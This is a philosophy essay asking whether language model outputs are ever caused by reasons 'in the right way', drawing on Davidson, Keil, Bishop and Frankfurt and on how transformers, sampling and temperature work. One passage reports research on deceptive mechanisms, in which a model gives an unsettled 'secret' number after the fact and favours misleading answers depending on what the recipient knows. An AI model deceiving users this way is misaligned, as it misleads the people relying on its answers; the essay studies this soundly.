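# Whether all language model behaviour is globally deviant

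## Acting for a reason, deviant causation and how a language model produces text

The causal theory of action holds that a person acts intentionally when her reasons cause her behaviour in the right way. For example, an arm's going up is part of an action if it is caused by its owner's wish to hail a taxi, but not if it happens because somebody tickled her in her sleep. The theory explains this difference by what caused the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes it as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action, though it has always had opponents.

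Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are an awkward case for the causal theory of acting for a reason. They answer questions, recommend one course over another and give grounds for the recommendation when a user asks. The claim of global deviance is that no model ever does any of this for a reason, because its internal workings always cause its output in the wrong way. Whether the claim is true depends partly on what counts as the right way, and partly on what happens in a model between the question and the answer.

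### Reasons as causes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his analysis, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair of attitudes a primary reason. Someone who puts sage in a stew, for example, may want to improve the taste and believe that sage will do so. Davidson deliberately uses "pro attitude" broadly, to cover desires and urges but also moral views, tastes, social conventions and private goals. A pro attitude does not require approval, since a man might want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

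A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In one of Davidson's examples, somebody flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, warns a prowler that the house is occupied. These are four descriptions of one action. The wish for light explains why the person flipped the switch but not why they warned the prowler, since they did not know a prowler was there.

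A person can have a reason that makes an action sensible, and perform the action, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut, and he also wants a bottle of cream soda, which he believes he can get at Gus's shop. Either desire would make the trip sensible, but suppose he went only for the haircut. According to Davidson, the difference is that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not.

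This is more a challenge than a proof. Davidson's opponents in the 1960s, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. When a driver raises an arm near a junction, for example, we understand the movement once we see it as a signal. Davidson agrees that reasons redescribe actions in this way. But a driver can see the turn coming, know that the rules call for a signal, and raise an arm for some other purpose. The movement then fits the pattern, but the pattern doesn't explain why the driver made it. Some philosophers have since tried to explain what it is to act because of a reason by appealing to the agent's goals rather than to causes. Causal theorists reply that nothing distinguishes the reason an agent acted on from one the agent merely had as plainly as causation does.

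On Davidson's theory, an agent can act for a reason without deliberating. It is enough that she has attitudes from which she could have reasoned her way to the action if she had been aware of them and had had the time. The theory also does not require a known law linking reasons of one kind to actions of another. Similarly, anyone who sees a rock hit a window can be certain that the rock broke it without being able to predict which blows break which windows. Davidson thinks some law must cover an action and the reason that caused it, but the law may be stated in neurological, chemical or physical terms that do not mention reasons. The agent can also be wrong about her own reasons. A woman who poisons a suffering man may believe she did it to spare him pain when she actually wanted him out of the way.

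Later philosophers added intention to belief and desire. A person may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can provide them, and still not go until she forms an intention to go. Davidson also came to accept that intentions are states in addition to beliefs and desires. A "reason state" is an internal state, such as a belief, a desire or an intention, whose content would make the behaviour sensible.

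### Where the causal route can go wrong

In what philosophers call deviant causation, a reason state causes exactly the behaviour it would justify but is not the reason for which the agent behaves that way. In Davidson's 1973 example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens and the other man falls. The conditions for acting for a reason seem to be met, since a desire and a fitting belief caused the behaviour they would justify. Yet the climber never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally.

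The problem remains even when the agent has an intention, not just a wish and a belief. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, repeats a case from Alfred Mele about a philosopher who hopes to distract his commentator and forms the intention to spill his water. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks over the glass. In Paul's general recipe for such cases, an intention sets off an involuntary bodily response that happens to fulfil it.

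The causal route can also go wrong after the agent has acted. Davidson borrows a case from Daniel Bennett in which a man tries to kill someone by shooting at him and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted his victim dead and his attempt caused the death, but hardly anyone would say that he killed him intentionally.

The climber's causal chain goes wrong between the reason and the bodily movement, and the gunman's goes wrong between the movement and its later effects. Geert Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* lists several pairs of names for these two kinds of deviance and settles on "basic" and "non-basic". Basic deviance is the more serious charge because the climber did nothing intentionally, so on Davidson's view his case contains no action at all, whereas the gunman intentionally pulled the trigger. Non-basic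 deviance can also occur inside the agent's body. Keil mentions a would-be doctor who injects himself with a useless drug against nausea and hurts himself so badly with the needle that he vomits and feels better. The chain goes wrong inside his body, but only after he has acted, so the deviance is non-basic, as in the gunman's case.

### "In the right way"

Davidson says that the climber's attitudes did not cause the loosening "in the right way", which leaves open what the right way is. An obvious answer is that it involves practical reasoning. The wish and the belief should lead the agent to see that the movement serves the wish, and seeing this should lead to the movement. David Armstrong proposed something close to this, that the events must at least roughly follow the course the agent had reasoned out. This condition may rule out the gunman's case, because he expected the trigger to fire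 the gun and the bullet to hit the man, and the pigs were not part of his plan.

It does not solve the case of the climber. Suppose we also require that his wish to be free of the weight cause a wish to loosen his hold, and that this new wish cause the loosening. We would still have to say how each wish must produce its effect, because nervousness could be the link at either step. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the way in which attitudes must cause actions.

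There is a principled reason to despair of listing conditions that rule out every deviant route. Such a list would amount to a law of behaviour: whenever a person with certain beliefs and desires meets the conditions, an intentional action of a certain type follows. Davidson argued that no strict law of this sort can hold, whether in mental terms alone or in a mixture of mental and physical ones, because too many other things in a person's life and surroundings can interfere. Keil, who defends this pessimism, adds that there is no line in nature between normal and deviant chains. An effect of a medicine, for example, is a side effect because nobody wanted it, and side effects are not a natural kind in any physical science. He leaves open that physiologists might find a common fault behind cases like the climber's, for instance in the system that controls movement.

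Davidson still thought that reasons cause actions, but he also thought that nobody would be able to define the right kind of causing without using the idea of intentional action. This is also a problem for a sceptic who claims that every output of a language model fails the condition. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition, so the sceptic has to argue from clear cases, or from tests that sort the clear cases correctly.

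### Three tests

John Bishop, among others, proposed a test of what the behaviour depends on. As Keil describes it, behaviour passes only if it would have differed correspondingly had the content of the intention differed. The climber's behaviour fails this test. If he had wanted to lower his companion gently, or to let out only a metre of rope, the same attack of nerves would have opened his hands in the same way. Nor would his grip have adapted to new information, such as the discovery that a safety latch held the rope to his belt. Keil objects that a test about what would have happened under a different intention has no place in a theory that is only about one event causing another. This objection applies to the test as a repair of Davidson's definition, but it has less force for somebody who wants to find out how a given system works.

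Harry Frankfurt looked instead at what happens during the behaviour. He held that an agent acts when she guides her movements, and that she guides them when she is ready to correct them, even if she never has to. Di Nucci (2013) defends this view in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. A driver whose car coasts downhill may be content with its speed and direction and do nothing, but she still guides the car because she is prepared and able to intervene. The climber could not have stopped his hands, so he did not guide them. Frankfurt meant guidance to replace the causal theory, and so does Di Nucci. Others have added guidance to the theory by requiring that the desire keep steering the behaviour after starting it.

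A third proposal is to test whether the agent's success shows skill. A definition by Mele and Paul Moser, quoted by Di Nucci, includes a clause that counts an act as intentional if it manifests "a suitably reliable skill" and meets other conditions. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) develops a related idea, which he calls control. An agent has control over her behaviour when, across a specified range of circumstances, what she does repeatedly and flexibly matches her plans. Causation is non-deviant when an agent with such control carries out a plan in her normal way. A beginner's lucky basketball shot and a professional's shot may follow the same arc, but only the professional could make it again from a step further left. An unnerved climber has no comparable ability to let go of ropes by being nervous. Shepherd warns that engineers and biologists also find control in systems that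 nobody would call agents, so passing this test does not prove agency.

The tests can disagree. For example, a marksman cannot guide the bullet after he fires, yet a hit may still show his skill. None of the three tests is generally accepted as a definition of the right way. But the climber fails all of them, and we can apply each to a mechanism by asking what would change its output, what corrects that output, or how reliably it succeeds.

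### How a language model produces text

A language model is an artificial neural network, a system of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* how such a network turns one piece of text into the next.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then maps each token to a vector, which is a list of numbers. This initial vector is the same for a given token wherever the token appears.

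The network revises the vectors layer by layer to fit the context, mainly through a mechanism called attention. For each token, attention computes how relevant the other available tokens are and mixes in information from them in proportion to their relevance. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the vector for "it" can take up information from "class". The patterns of numbers that the network computes between input and output are called its internal states, or activations. After training, the weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, whereas the internal states depend on the text that the model is processing. If a model has anything like a belief about a question it is given, the natural place to look for that belief is in its internal states.

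The network uses the final vector at the end of the text to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. As an invented example, if the text so far is "The climber let go of the", the model might give "rope" a probability of 0.8 and "ledge" 0.15, and spread the remaining 0.05 over all other tokens.

Then the system picks a token. It can take the most probable one, but more often it samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so "rope" would come up about four times in five. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less varied. Because the network sets only the probabilities, a reason state in a model, if there is one, can affect a sampled token only by making it more or less likely. This kind of chance does not by itself rule out skill, because skill requires reliable success,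 not certainty.

The system adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this, one token at a time, until the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer or the answer reaches a length limit. Each token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so an early mistake or decision can affect everything after it. Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and because of this loop, the written steps can influence the result.

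The weights come from training. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts them over a body of text, often trillions of words long, so that the network gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example conversations, on human or automatic ratings of its answers, or on success at tasks, which makes it a model that people can talk to and use for tasks.

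The two kinds of deviance have rough counterparts in language models. A fault between an internal state and the token would correspond to the climber's case. A fault between the text and its later effects, such as a wrong instruction that happens to fix a user's computer, would correspond to the pigs. The claim of global deviance concerns the first kind of fault.

Researchers can experiment on that stretch in a way that they cannot with a climber's nerves. They can change an internal state directly, hold the rest fixed and see what happens to the output. Millière and Buckner report an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. When Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from a model's internal states in 2022, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects,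 which shows that it had been using that information. But grammatical number is not a reason for anything, and erasure shows only that the output depends on the state, not that it follows the state's content. To test that, the experimenter has to switch "plural" to "singular" and see whether the verb changes to match, which is a form of Bishop's test that a laboratory can run.

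## The argument that no output is caused by reasons in the right way

A sceptic can accept that an internal state carrying grammatical number steers a model's choice of verb, and still hold that no reason ever steers an answer in a similar way. Suppose a user writes that the forecast is for rain and asks what to bring, and a model tells her to take an umbrella. A friend who gave this advice would probably have given it because he believed it would rain and wanted her to stay dry. According to the sceptic, nothing of the kind is ever true of the model. The argument goes like this:

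1. An output of a language model is an action only if a reason state causes it in the right way.
2. A reason state causes an output in the right way only if it does so because of what the state is about.
3. Next-token prediction connects a model's internal states to its outputs only by statistical association.
4. That connection holds for every output.
5. So no output of a language model is an action.

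The argument has a gap because nothing connects premise 2, which concerns what a state is about, to premise 3, which concerns statistics. The sceptic also has to hold that when a state's only link to an output is statistical, the state never causes that output in virtue of what it is about. Much of the disagreement over language models and reasons is about this unstated assumption.

### Which parts are in print

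Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form or used the name "global deviance" for a claim about language models. The numbered version is a reconstruction that combines premises from the philosophy of action with premises from recent writing about models.

Davidson, writing about people, required that a reason state cause the behaviour in the right way. Di Nucci, who follows Frankfurt, would reject this requirement and look at whether the model guides its output. This does little to weaken the sceptic's argument, because the sceptic could restate it in terms of guidance. The breadth of the word "action" is a bigger problem for the sceptic. People drum their fingers on a table for no reason, and some philosophers count this as an action. If those philosophers are right, the sceptic should conclude only that a model never produces an output for a reason.

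John Searle also demanded that content do the causing. Keil discusses his 1983 proposal that an action requires "continuous efficacy of intentional content", meaning that what the intention is about must keep making a difference for as long as the action lasts. Keil finds this too strong for cases like the gunman's, because the gunman can do nothing to keep his intention effective once the bullet has left the barrel. This objection does not affect the sceptic's argument, which covers only what happens between an internal state and a token.

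The words "because of what it is about" can mean two things, however. On a demanding reading, the content must have a causal effect of its own, beyond that of the physical or numerical state that carries it. Human reasons are unlikely to meet this standard, since anyone who traced the nerve signals behind a friend's advice would find only electrical and chemical causes. On a modest reading, which is close to Bishop's test, a different content need only have led to a correspondingly different output. Only the modest reading allows the sceptic to exclude models without also excluding people. But the sceptic must then show that models' outputs do not depend on content in this way, which is partly a question of fact.

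The remaining premises, about statistical association, come from authors who were arguing about meaning, understanding or moral responsibility and not about deviant causation.

### Words without meanings

The best-known early source is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They start from the view that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Training text contains only the forms, so on their view a model has no access to the meanings. They say it stitches forms together according to how they combined in its training data, without any intention to communicate or any model of the world or of the reader's mind. The text seems coherent to readers because they treat it like other people's words and automatically work out what the writer must know and want.

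Bender and colleagues also point to experiments in which researchers altered language tests to remove accidental cues that the models had relied on. These experiments are good evidence that the models of that time took shortcuts on those tests, but they cannot show that every later model takes shortcuts on everything. In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender describes the phrase as one attempt to make vivid what these models do when people use them to produce text.

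Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give a more detailed argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. It is closer to the theory of action because it depends on intentions. In their main example, a speaker called Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. They hold that her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose she thinks she has seen the animal, but it is a cricket bat and her listeners can all see that. What she said still seems false, although they naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could have belonged to a different language with different meanings. They conclude that an output has no literal meaning unless its producer has suitable intentions.

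These intentions need not be conscious or even expressible in words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. Sita intends to say that the animal is stuck if her thought that the animal is stuck explains why she says so. This is very nearly the causal theory of action applied to speech.

They give several grounds for denying that language models have such connections:

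- The program that cuts text into tokens goes by how often sequences of characters occur, so it loses information about which pieces carry meaning.
- The token for "bat" has the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- The same type of network can process images, brain scans or protein sequences, and nothing in it marks its data as language.
- Training teaches a model to predict tokens from start to finish, so any beliefs it had would be about which tokens go together.

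They also compare how Sita and a model would answer someone asking for directions from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita works out which places the names refer to, remembers that the F train stops near the university, and says so because she wants to answer sincerely. They argue that the model has no memories of the places or trains to consult, only information about sequences of tokens.

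Some of these grounds are weak. The point about "bat" is true only of the initial vector, which attention then revises to fit the context. The way the program splits text shows that the input does not come with its meaningful units marked, but neither does the speech a child hears. The claim that models remember only tokens is the point in dispute.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye come closest to the sceptic's premise about content in a thought experiment near the end of their paper. It responds to Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's suggestion that a model's text gets its meaning from its training data roughly as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. In the thought experiment, a community speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the meanings changed but the statistics of the training text stayed the same, training would plausibly produce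 the same weights, and the model would give the same outputs. It would still print "Take an umbrella", though in English* that might be advice about trains. Meaning therefore seems to make no difference to the model's output.

The English* test is much harsher than Bishop's, and people would fail it too. Bishop's test changes what the agent intends, whereas the English* test changes only what the words mean and leaves the inside of the model as it was. If the meanings of a person's words changed but his brain stayed the same, he would still make the same sounds.

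It is also unclear whether the meanings could vary so freely. People write "umbrella" near "rain" largely because umbrellas keep off rain. For a text in English* to have the same statistics, its words would have to refer to things that are related in much the same way. So the test shows at most that text alone cannot determine which of several similarly structured subjects a model's states are about.

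### Statistics in place of reasons

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, comes nearest to the claim that statistics excludes reasons from every output. The paper argues that only an agent that takes on commitments can be morally responsible. Such an agent needs states that are about something for the agent itself, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet holds that free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility, consists in this kind of agency, and that language models lack it and so are not responsible for their outputs.

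A thermometer illustrates what Keshet thinks is missing. When it shows 22°C, the reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake in the way a person does who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard.

The most important passage on acting for reasons is Keshet's reply to compatibilists, who hold that an action can be free even though it has causes, provided that the process behind it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this condition but denies that language models meet it. Keshet argues that statistical correlations govern their behaviour, rather than "reasons-responsive control", and that models do not evaluate reasons, recognise them as reasons or endorse their outputs as commitments. For example, a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and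 justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

Keshet extends the claim to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, compare several answers or search through a tree of partial solutions. The steps still come from next-token prediction, and the choice among alternatives usually depends on likelihood, consistency or an outside score. If a model writes several explanations of a problem and keeps the most common one, it has not understood them as competing reasons. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) also treats reasoning as an advanced feature that runs on token completion and does not make a model fundamentally different from other token completers.

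Both papers are right that language models produce written steps one token at a time, but how a process runs does not settle what it does. Davidson thought the law covering a human action might be purely physical or chemical, but he did not conclude that people have no reasons.

The randomness of sampling does not support a claim about every output either. Keshet argues convincingly that random variation does not amount to choice. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that Sita chooses among wordings that all express the same thought, whereas random draws can lead a model to give inconsistent answers to the same question. But a system that always takes the highest-scoring token makes no random draws, and the sceptic's conclusion is supposed to cover its outputs too.

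Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. It covers only pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token of existing text and never samples its own outputs. In post-training on task success, however, the model generates its own answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights according to how successful those answers were. The sceptic needs a separate argument for models trained this way.

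*Against Coercion* (2026) uses the same idea of responding to reasons but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It takes the idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whom Keshet also cites. According to *Against Coercion*, weak responsiveness is enough, so an agent need not be perfectly rational or always choose the best action. Current models, it says, arguably show some weak responsiveness already. The disagreement is largely about the standard. Keshet requires an agent to recognise reasons as reasons and to take a stand on them. Davidson's theory requires less, since an agent can act for a reason without deliberating. A model could therefore fail Keshet's condition and still meet Davidson's.

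### Missing, idle and deviant reasons

These papers describe different failures. When a model tells a user to take an umbrella, it may have no reason for the advice, it may have a reason that plays no part in causing the advice, or its reason may cause the advice in the wrong way, which makes the advice deviant.

If the reason is missing, the model has no internal state about the weather or keeping the user dry. The word "rain" in her question only makes the word "umbrella" more likely.

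An idle reason exists but has no effect. Suppose a shop that sells umbrellas has instructed the chatbot to recommend one in every conversation. The model may represent the coming rain and may even have the goal of keeping the user dry, but it would have given her the same advice on a cloudless day. Its belief about the rain is idle, as Larry's wish for cream soda was.

In the deviant case, the model represents the rain and has the goal of keeping the user dry, and these two states cause its advice, but in the wrong way. For example, they might together disturb the network so that it produces a stock phrase about rainy days, which happens to contain the word "umbrella". As in the climber's case, the model would have produced the same phrase if its goal had been to get the user soaked.

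In principle, an experimenter could tell these cases apart by intervening on the state that represents rain:

| | Erase the state | Switch it from rain to sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reason | There is nothing to erase | There is nothing to switch |
| Idle reason | The advice stays the same | The advice stays the same |
| Deviant reason | The advice changes or breaks down | Any change in the advice fits sunshine only by luck |
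| Acting for the reason | The model becomes less likely to mention an umbrella | The model says that she can leave the umbrella at home |

Asking the model why it gave the advice is less useful. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov 2026) describes a game in which a user tells a model to pick a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. Suppose the model always outputs the highest-scoring token until that last answer, which it samples at random. Every run then has the same internal states up to the final question, but different runs can end with different numbers. So the model cannot have settled on 7 in one run and 4 in another before the user asked. A model that explains its umbrella advice by mentioning the rain may likewise be giving a reason that was absent, or had no effect,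 when it gave the advice.

Shkolnikov does not conclude that outputs are never caused by reasons in the right way. Interventions on two families of open models gave direct evidence that what information the recipient has can affect whether a model favours a misleading answer. Shkolnikov adds that even such a mechanism would not establish that the model is an agent.

Most of the published arguments are about missing reasons. Bender and colleagues deny that the text is produced with any communicative intent or model of the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat an intention as a link from thought to speech, but they mainly argue that a model has no suitable thought to link. Their English* case is an exception, because it is meant to show that meaning makes no difference to the output, which would be true of an idle reason and, on the modest reading, of a deviant one. Keshet's denial of intrinsic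 intentionality also concerns missing reasons, while the contrast between correlation and control could apply to missing, idle and deviant reasons. None of them argues that the outputs are deviant in the strict sense.

Anyone who calls the umbrella advice deviant has to grant that the model has something like a belief about the weather and a goal for the user, and that these helped to cause its answer. Bender and colleagues would accept none of this. A sceptic cannot say that the reason for a single output is both missing and deviant, but can say that every output either lacks a reason or has one that causes it in the wrong way. This would be enough to conclude that no output is an action. It is harder to support, though, because evidence that one model has no beliefs about the weather is not evidence that another model's beliefs cause its outputs in the wrong way.

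Some doubts about the agency of models are unrelated to these failures. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and deny that it is an autonomous agent, partly because it does not generate its own norms or goals. A model could give the umbrella advice for the right reason and still fail this condition, because its goal of keeping users dry might have come from its developers.

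### Whether every output could be deviant

A causal chain is deviant only in comparison with some other chain, so Keil asks what deviant chains deviate from. That question is awkward for anyone who thinks that all of a model's outputs are deviant.

If all of a model's outputs come about in the same way, that is the model's usual way, so none of them can deviate from it. Shepherd's account raises a similar difficulty because it compares behaviour with the agent's own normal way of carrying out plans. A sceptic who adopted it would have to argue that models have no control over their outputs at all.

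Keil's own answer depends on what the agent would say afterwards. The gunman can sincerely say that he did not mean to do it like that. He could not have ruled out the pigs beforehand, since he had not thought of them. Intentions leave most details open, much as *Madame Bovary* leaves open whether its heroine has a mole on her shoulder. Once the gunman knows what happened, he can state his intention more precisely. The chain is deviant because it does not match this more precise version.

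Small surprises in how an action unfolds do not make its causation deviant. A footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper on its way into the net has still scored intentionally. For such cases, Keil adopts Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have acted differently had he known about the complication in advance.

On this view, global deviance looks implausible. A model without intentions has no intention to state more precisely, so its outputs cannot deviate from what it intended. A model with intentions would have to be disposed to say of every output that it did not mean to produce it that way, and it is hard to see why it would be. A person who learns that her advice depended on electrical signals between nerve cells does not say that she never meant to give it that way.

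Another objection would rule out global deviance. In the 1950s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a comparison with counterfeit coins to answer Descartes's worry that our senses might always deceive us. Counterfeit coins need genuine ones to imitate, so coins cannot all be counterfeit. Deviant causation seems to need normal causation in a similar way, so causation by reasons cannot all be deviant.

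But the sceptic is talking only about language models. Every coin in a drawer can be counterfeit as long as there are genuine coins elsewhere. Grant (1956), in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*, makes the general point in response to Norman Malcolm, who had argued that if we called all words vague, "vague" would no longer contrast with anything and would become useless. Grant replies that we could still talk about the vague outline of a figure, or say that the water in a brook is clearer than the water in a pond. We can meaningfully apply one of two opposites to a whole class if the contrast still holds outside that class. We are right to do so if the members of the class really resemble the other things we describe that way.

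The sceptic needs a contrast between normal and deviant cases, and human action provides one. A friend who recommends an umbrella because of the rain is the normal case, and the climber is the deviant one. The sceptic claims that every output of a language model resembles the climber's loosened grip. This is coherent as long as "normal" refers to something a machine could share in principle. If it meant "by way of a human nervous system", both models and octopuses would be deviant by definition.

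A language model is not much like the climber, however. His nervousness produced what he wanted by luck, and on another day it might have made him grip the rope more tightly. A model that recommends umbrellas for rain, sunscreen for sunshine and boots for snow across thousands of conversations is not lucky in this way. Keil reports that Mele imagined agents whose muscles shut down whenever anything interferes between their intention and their movement, so that they can never do what the climber did. The sceptic has to imagine the reverse, a creature whose every wish takes effect through an attack of nerves. If the attacks reliably produced whatever the creature wished for, we would probably decide that this was how it acted.

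The sceptic can instead explain the reliability by the reasons of the people who wrote the training text. Perhaps the model reproduces the patterns those reasons left behind, as a photocopy of a sensible letter is itself sensible. This is a serious suggestion, but it implies that the model either has no reasons of its own or has reasons that don't affect its advice. For its reasons to be deviant every time, its states about rain and about keeping the user dry would have to cause the advice in a way that didn't depend on their content, and the advice would still have to fit that content every time.

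A single output caused by a reason in the right way would refute the claim that every output fails. The sceptic could not dismiss it as a rare exception, because the argument is that next-token prediction prevents reasons from causing outputs in the right way, and every output comes from next-token prediction. It would show that the method does not exclude reasons, and how often models act for them would become something to investigate. Failures could not prove the sceptic's claim in the same way, because even after a thousand pieces of advice whose reasons had no effect, the next piece might have a reason that did.

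In a good case, an experimenter might find one state in the model that represents rain and another that represents the goal of keeping the user dry. When she switches rain to sunshine, the advice changes to leaving the umbrella at home. When she reverses the goal, the advice is to go without an umbrella in the rain. When the user mentions a wind too strong for an umbrella, the advice is to wear a raincoat. A sceptic could then no longer claim that the states have no effect on the advice, or that they would have had the same effect whatever they represented. The sceptic could still ask whether the states are really about rain, and the results would not make the model morally responsible or show that it sets its own goals.

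## What "statistical association" means inside a model

According to premise 3 of the sceptic's argument, next-token prediction connects a model's internal states to its outputs only by statistical association. That phrase is misleading as a description of how states lead to outputs, though it fits the text the model learned from and the quantity its output estimates well enough.

### Associations in the text and in the output

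In the training data, "umbrella" appears near "rain" far more often than near "sunshine", and pre-training adjusts a model's weights to fit associations like this. But these associations are facts about the text, and knowing them isn't enough to know what training produced inside the model. A doctor may learn from statistics that smokers get lung cancer more often than other people. When she then advises a patient to stop smoking, she has a reason for her advice, even though she learned it from statistics.

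The output is statistical too, since a base model estimates how likely each token is to come next. But we can't tell from a probability alone how it was calculated. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain, for example, may have simulated the atmosphere or counted how often it rained on similar days.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, finds the same ambiguity in Bender and colleagues' remark about stitching linguistic forms together. The remark could describe the task, which is to produce tokens that fit the patterns in a body of text. Yetman calls that reading trivial. The remark could also describe the algorithm, in which case the model draws at random from an enormous stored table of combinations. That would be a substantial claim, and it would need to be shown. Premise 3 is also about how the model works, so the sceptic cannot support it just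 by describing the task.

### From the internal state to the output

Suppose a simplified model has written "You should" and the next token can only be "take" or "leave", followed in either case by "your umbrella". One number in its internal state, *r*, is 1 when the user's text forecasts rain and −1 when it forecasts sunshine. The model gives "take" a score of 2 + *r* and "leave" a score of 2 − *r*. A real model has thousands of such numbers and tens of thousands of tokens, but it turns scores into probabilities in the same way.

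When the forecast is for rain, the scores are 3 and 1. The model converts them with a formula called softmax:

probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens

Here e is about 2.718 and T is the temperature, set to 1 for now. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ is about 2.7, "take" gets 20.1 ÷ 22.8, or about 0.88, and "leave" gets about 0.12.

Now an experimenter changes only the state, setting *r* to −1 instead of 1 and keeping the prompt and training data the same. The scores become 1 and 3, and the probabilities swap, so that "leave" has 0.88 and "take" has 0.12.

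This is causation in the ordinary sense. A barometer's reading is associated with storms because it tends to fall before them, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. If *r* were related to "take" only by that kind of association, changing *r* would have made no difference.

Some internal states are like the needle. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes an experiment on the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers had found a pattern in its internal states that encoded the entropy of its output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible tokens. When they pushed the internal states towards 20 entropy values, from 0 to 0.93 on their scale, the actual entropy of the output moved by no more than 0.06. When they did the same with a pattern that encoded surprise, meaning how improbable a token had been, the entropy of the output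 moved by roughly as much as they had pushed.

Premise 3 is about right for the entropy pattern but wrong for the surprise pattern. Neither pattern is a reason for anything, but the experiment shows that next-token prediction does not limit a model to association only. A sceptic who thinks a particular state is only associated with the output has to test that state.

### Chance is not choice

A random draw still turns the probabilities into a token. As Keshet argues, that draw is not a choice, because it does not weigh staying dry against carrying an umbrella. But the state has already affected the outcome by setting the probabilities. Anything in the model that resembles weighing reasons would have to happen before the draw.

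Developers can also make the draw less random by lowering the temperature. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the scores to 6 and 2, which raises the probability of "take" from 0.88 to about 0.98. A temperature of 0 removes the draw, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains.

Answers can vary even at temperature zero. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different answers. The first difference appeared at around the 103rd token. The differences came from arithmetic, not sampling. The number of requests a server handles together affects how it groups its calculations, and therefore how it rounds the results. When the lab fixed the grouping, all 1,000 answers were identical.

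Even above a temperature of 0, the draws usually come from a program that calculates random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed, so they are not strictly random. Software described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lets users set the seed and get reproducible answers with sampling switched on.

The premise would fail even if the randomness were real. Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never get it and the mutations involved may be partly a matter of chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this example to show that if causes had to guarantee their effects, we would have to suspend judgement about even our best-supported causal claims. On probabilistic theories, a cause only has to make its effect more likely. Compared with sunshine, the rain state raises the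 probability of "take" from 0.12 to 0.88, a much bigger difference than most causes in medicine make.

The sceptic is right about some individual outputs, because the system samples its answers. About one time in eight, it produces "leave" even though the state represents rain. The state made that answer less likely, so the state cannot be the reason for it, and the user gets bad advice by chance. But global deviance requires the other seven answers to be deviant too, and chance does not explain how they could be.

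### What the model would have said

Bishop's test is whether the behaviour would have been different if the intention had been different. When a model's answers are sampled, it isn't obvious what this means. If a user mentioned rain and the model answered "take", applying the test would involve deciding whether it would have answered "leave" had she mentioned sunshine.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends the simplest way to find out what a model would have answered to a different prompt, which is to run it on that prompt. If the model answers "leave" in 88% of runs about sunshine, then the probability that it would have answered "leave" if asked about sunshine is 0.88, whatever it answered about rain. Beckers calls this the simple semantics.

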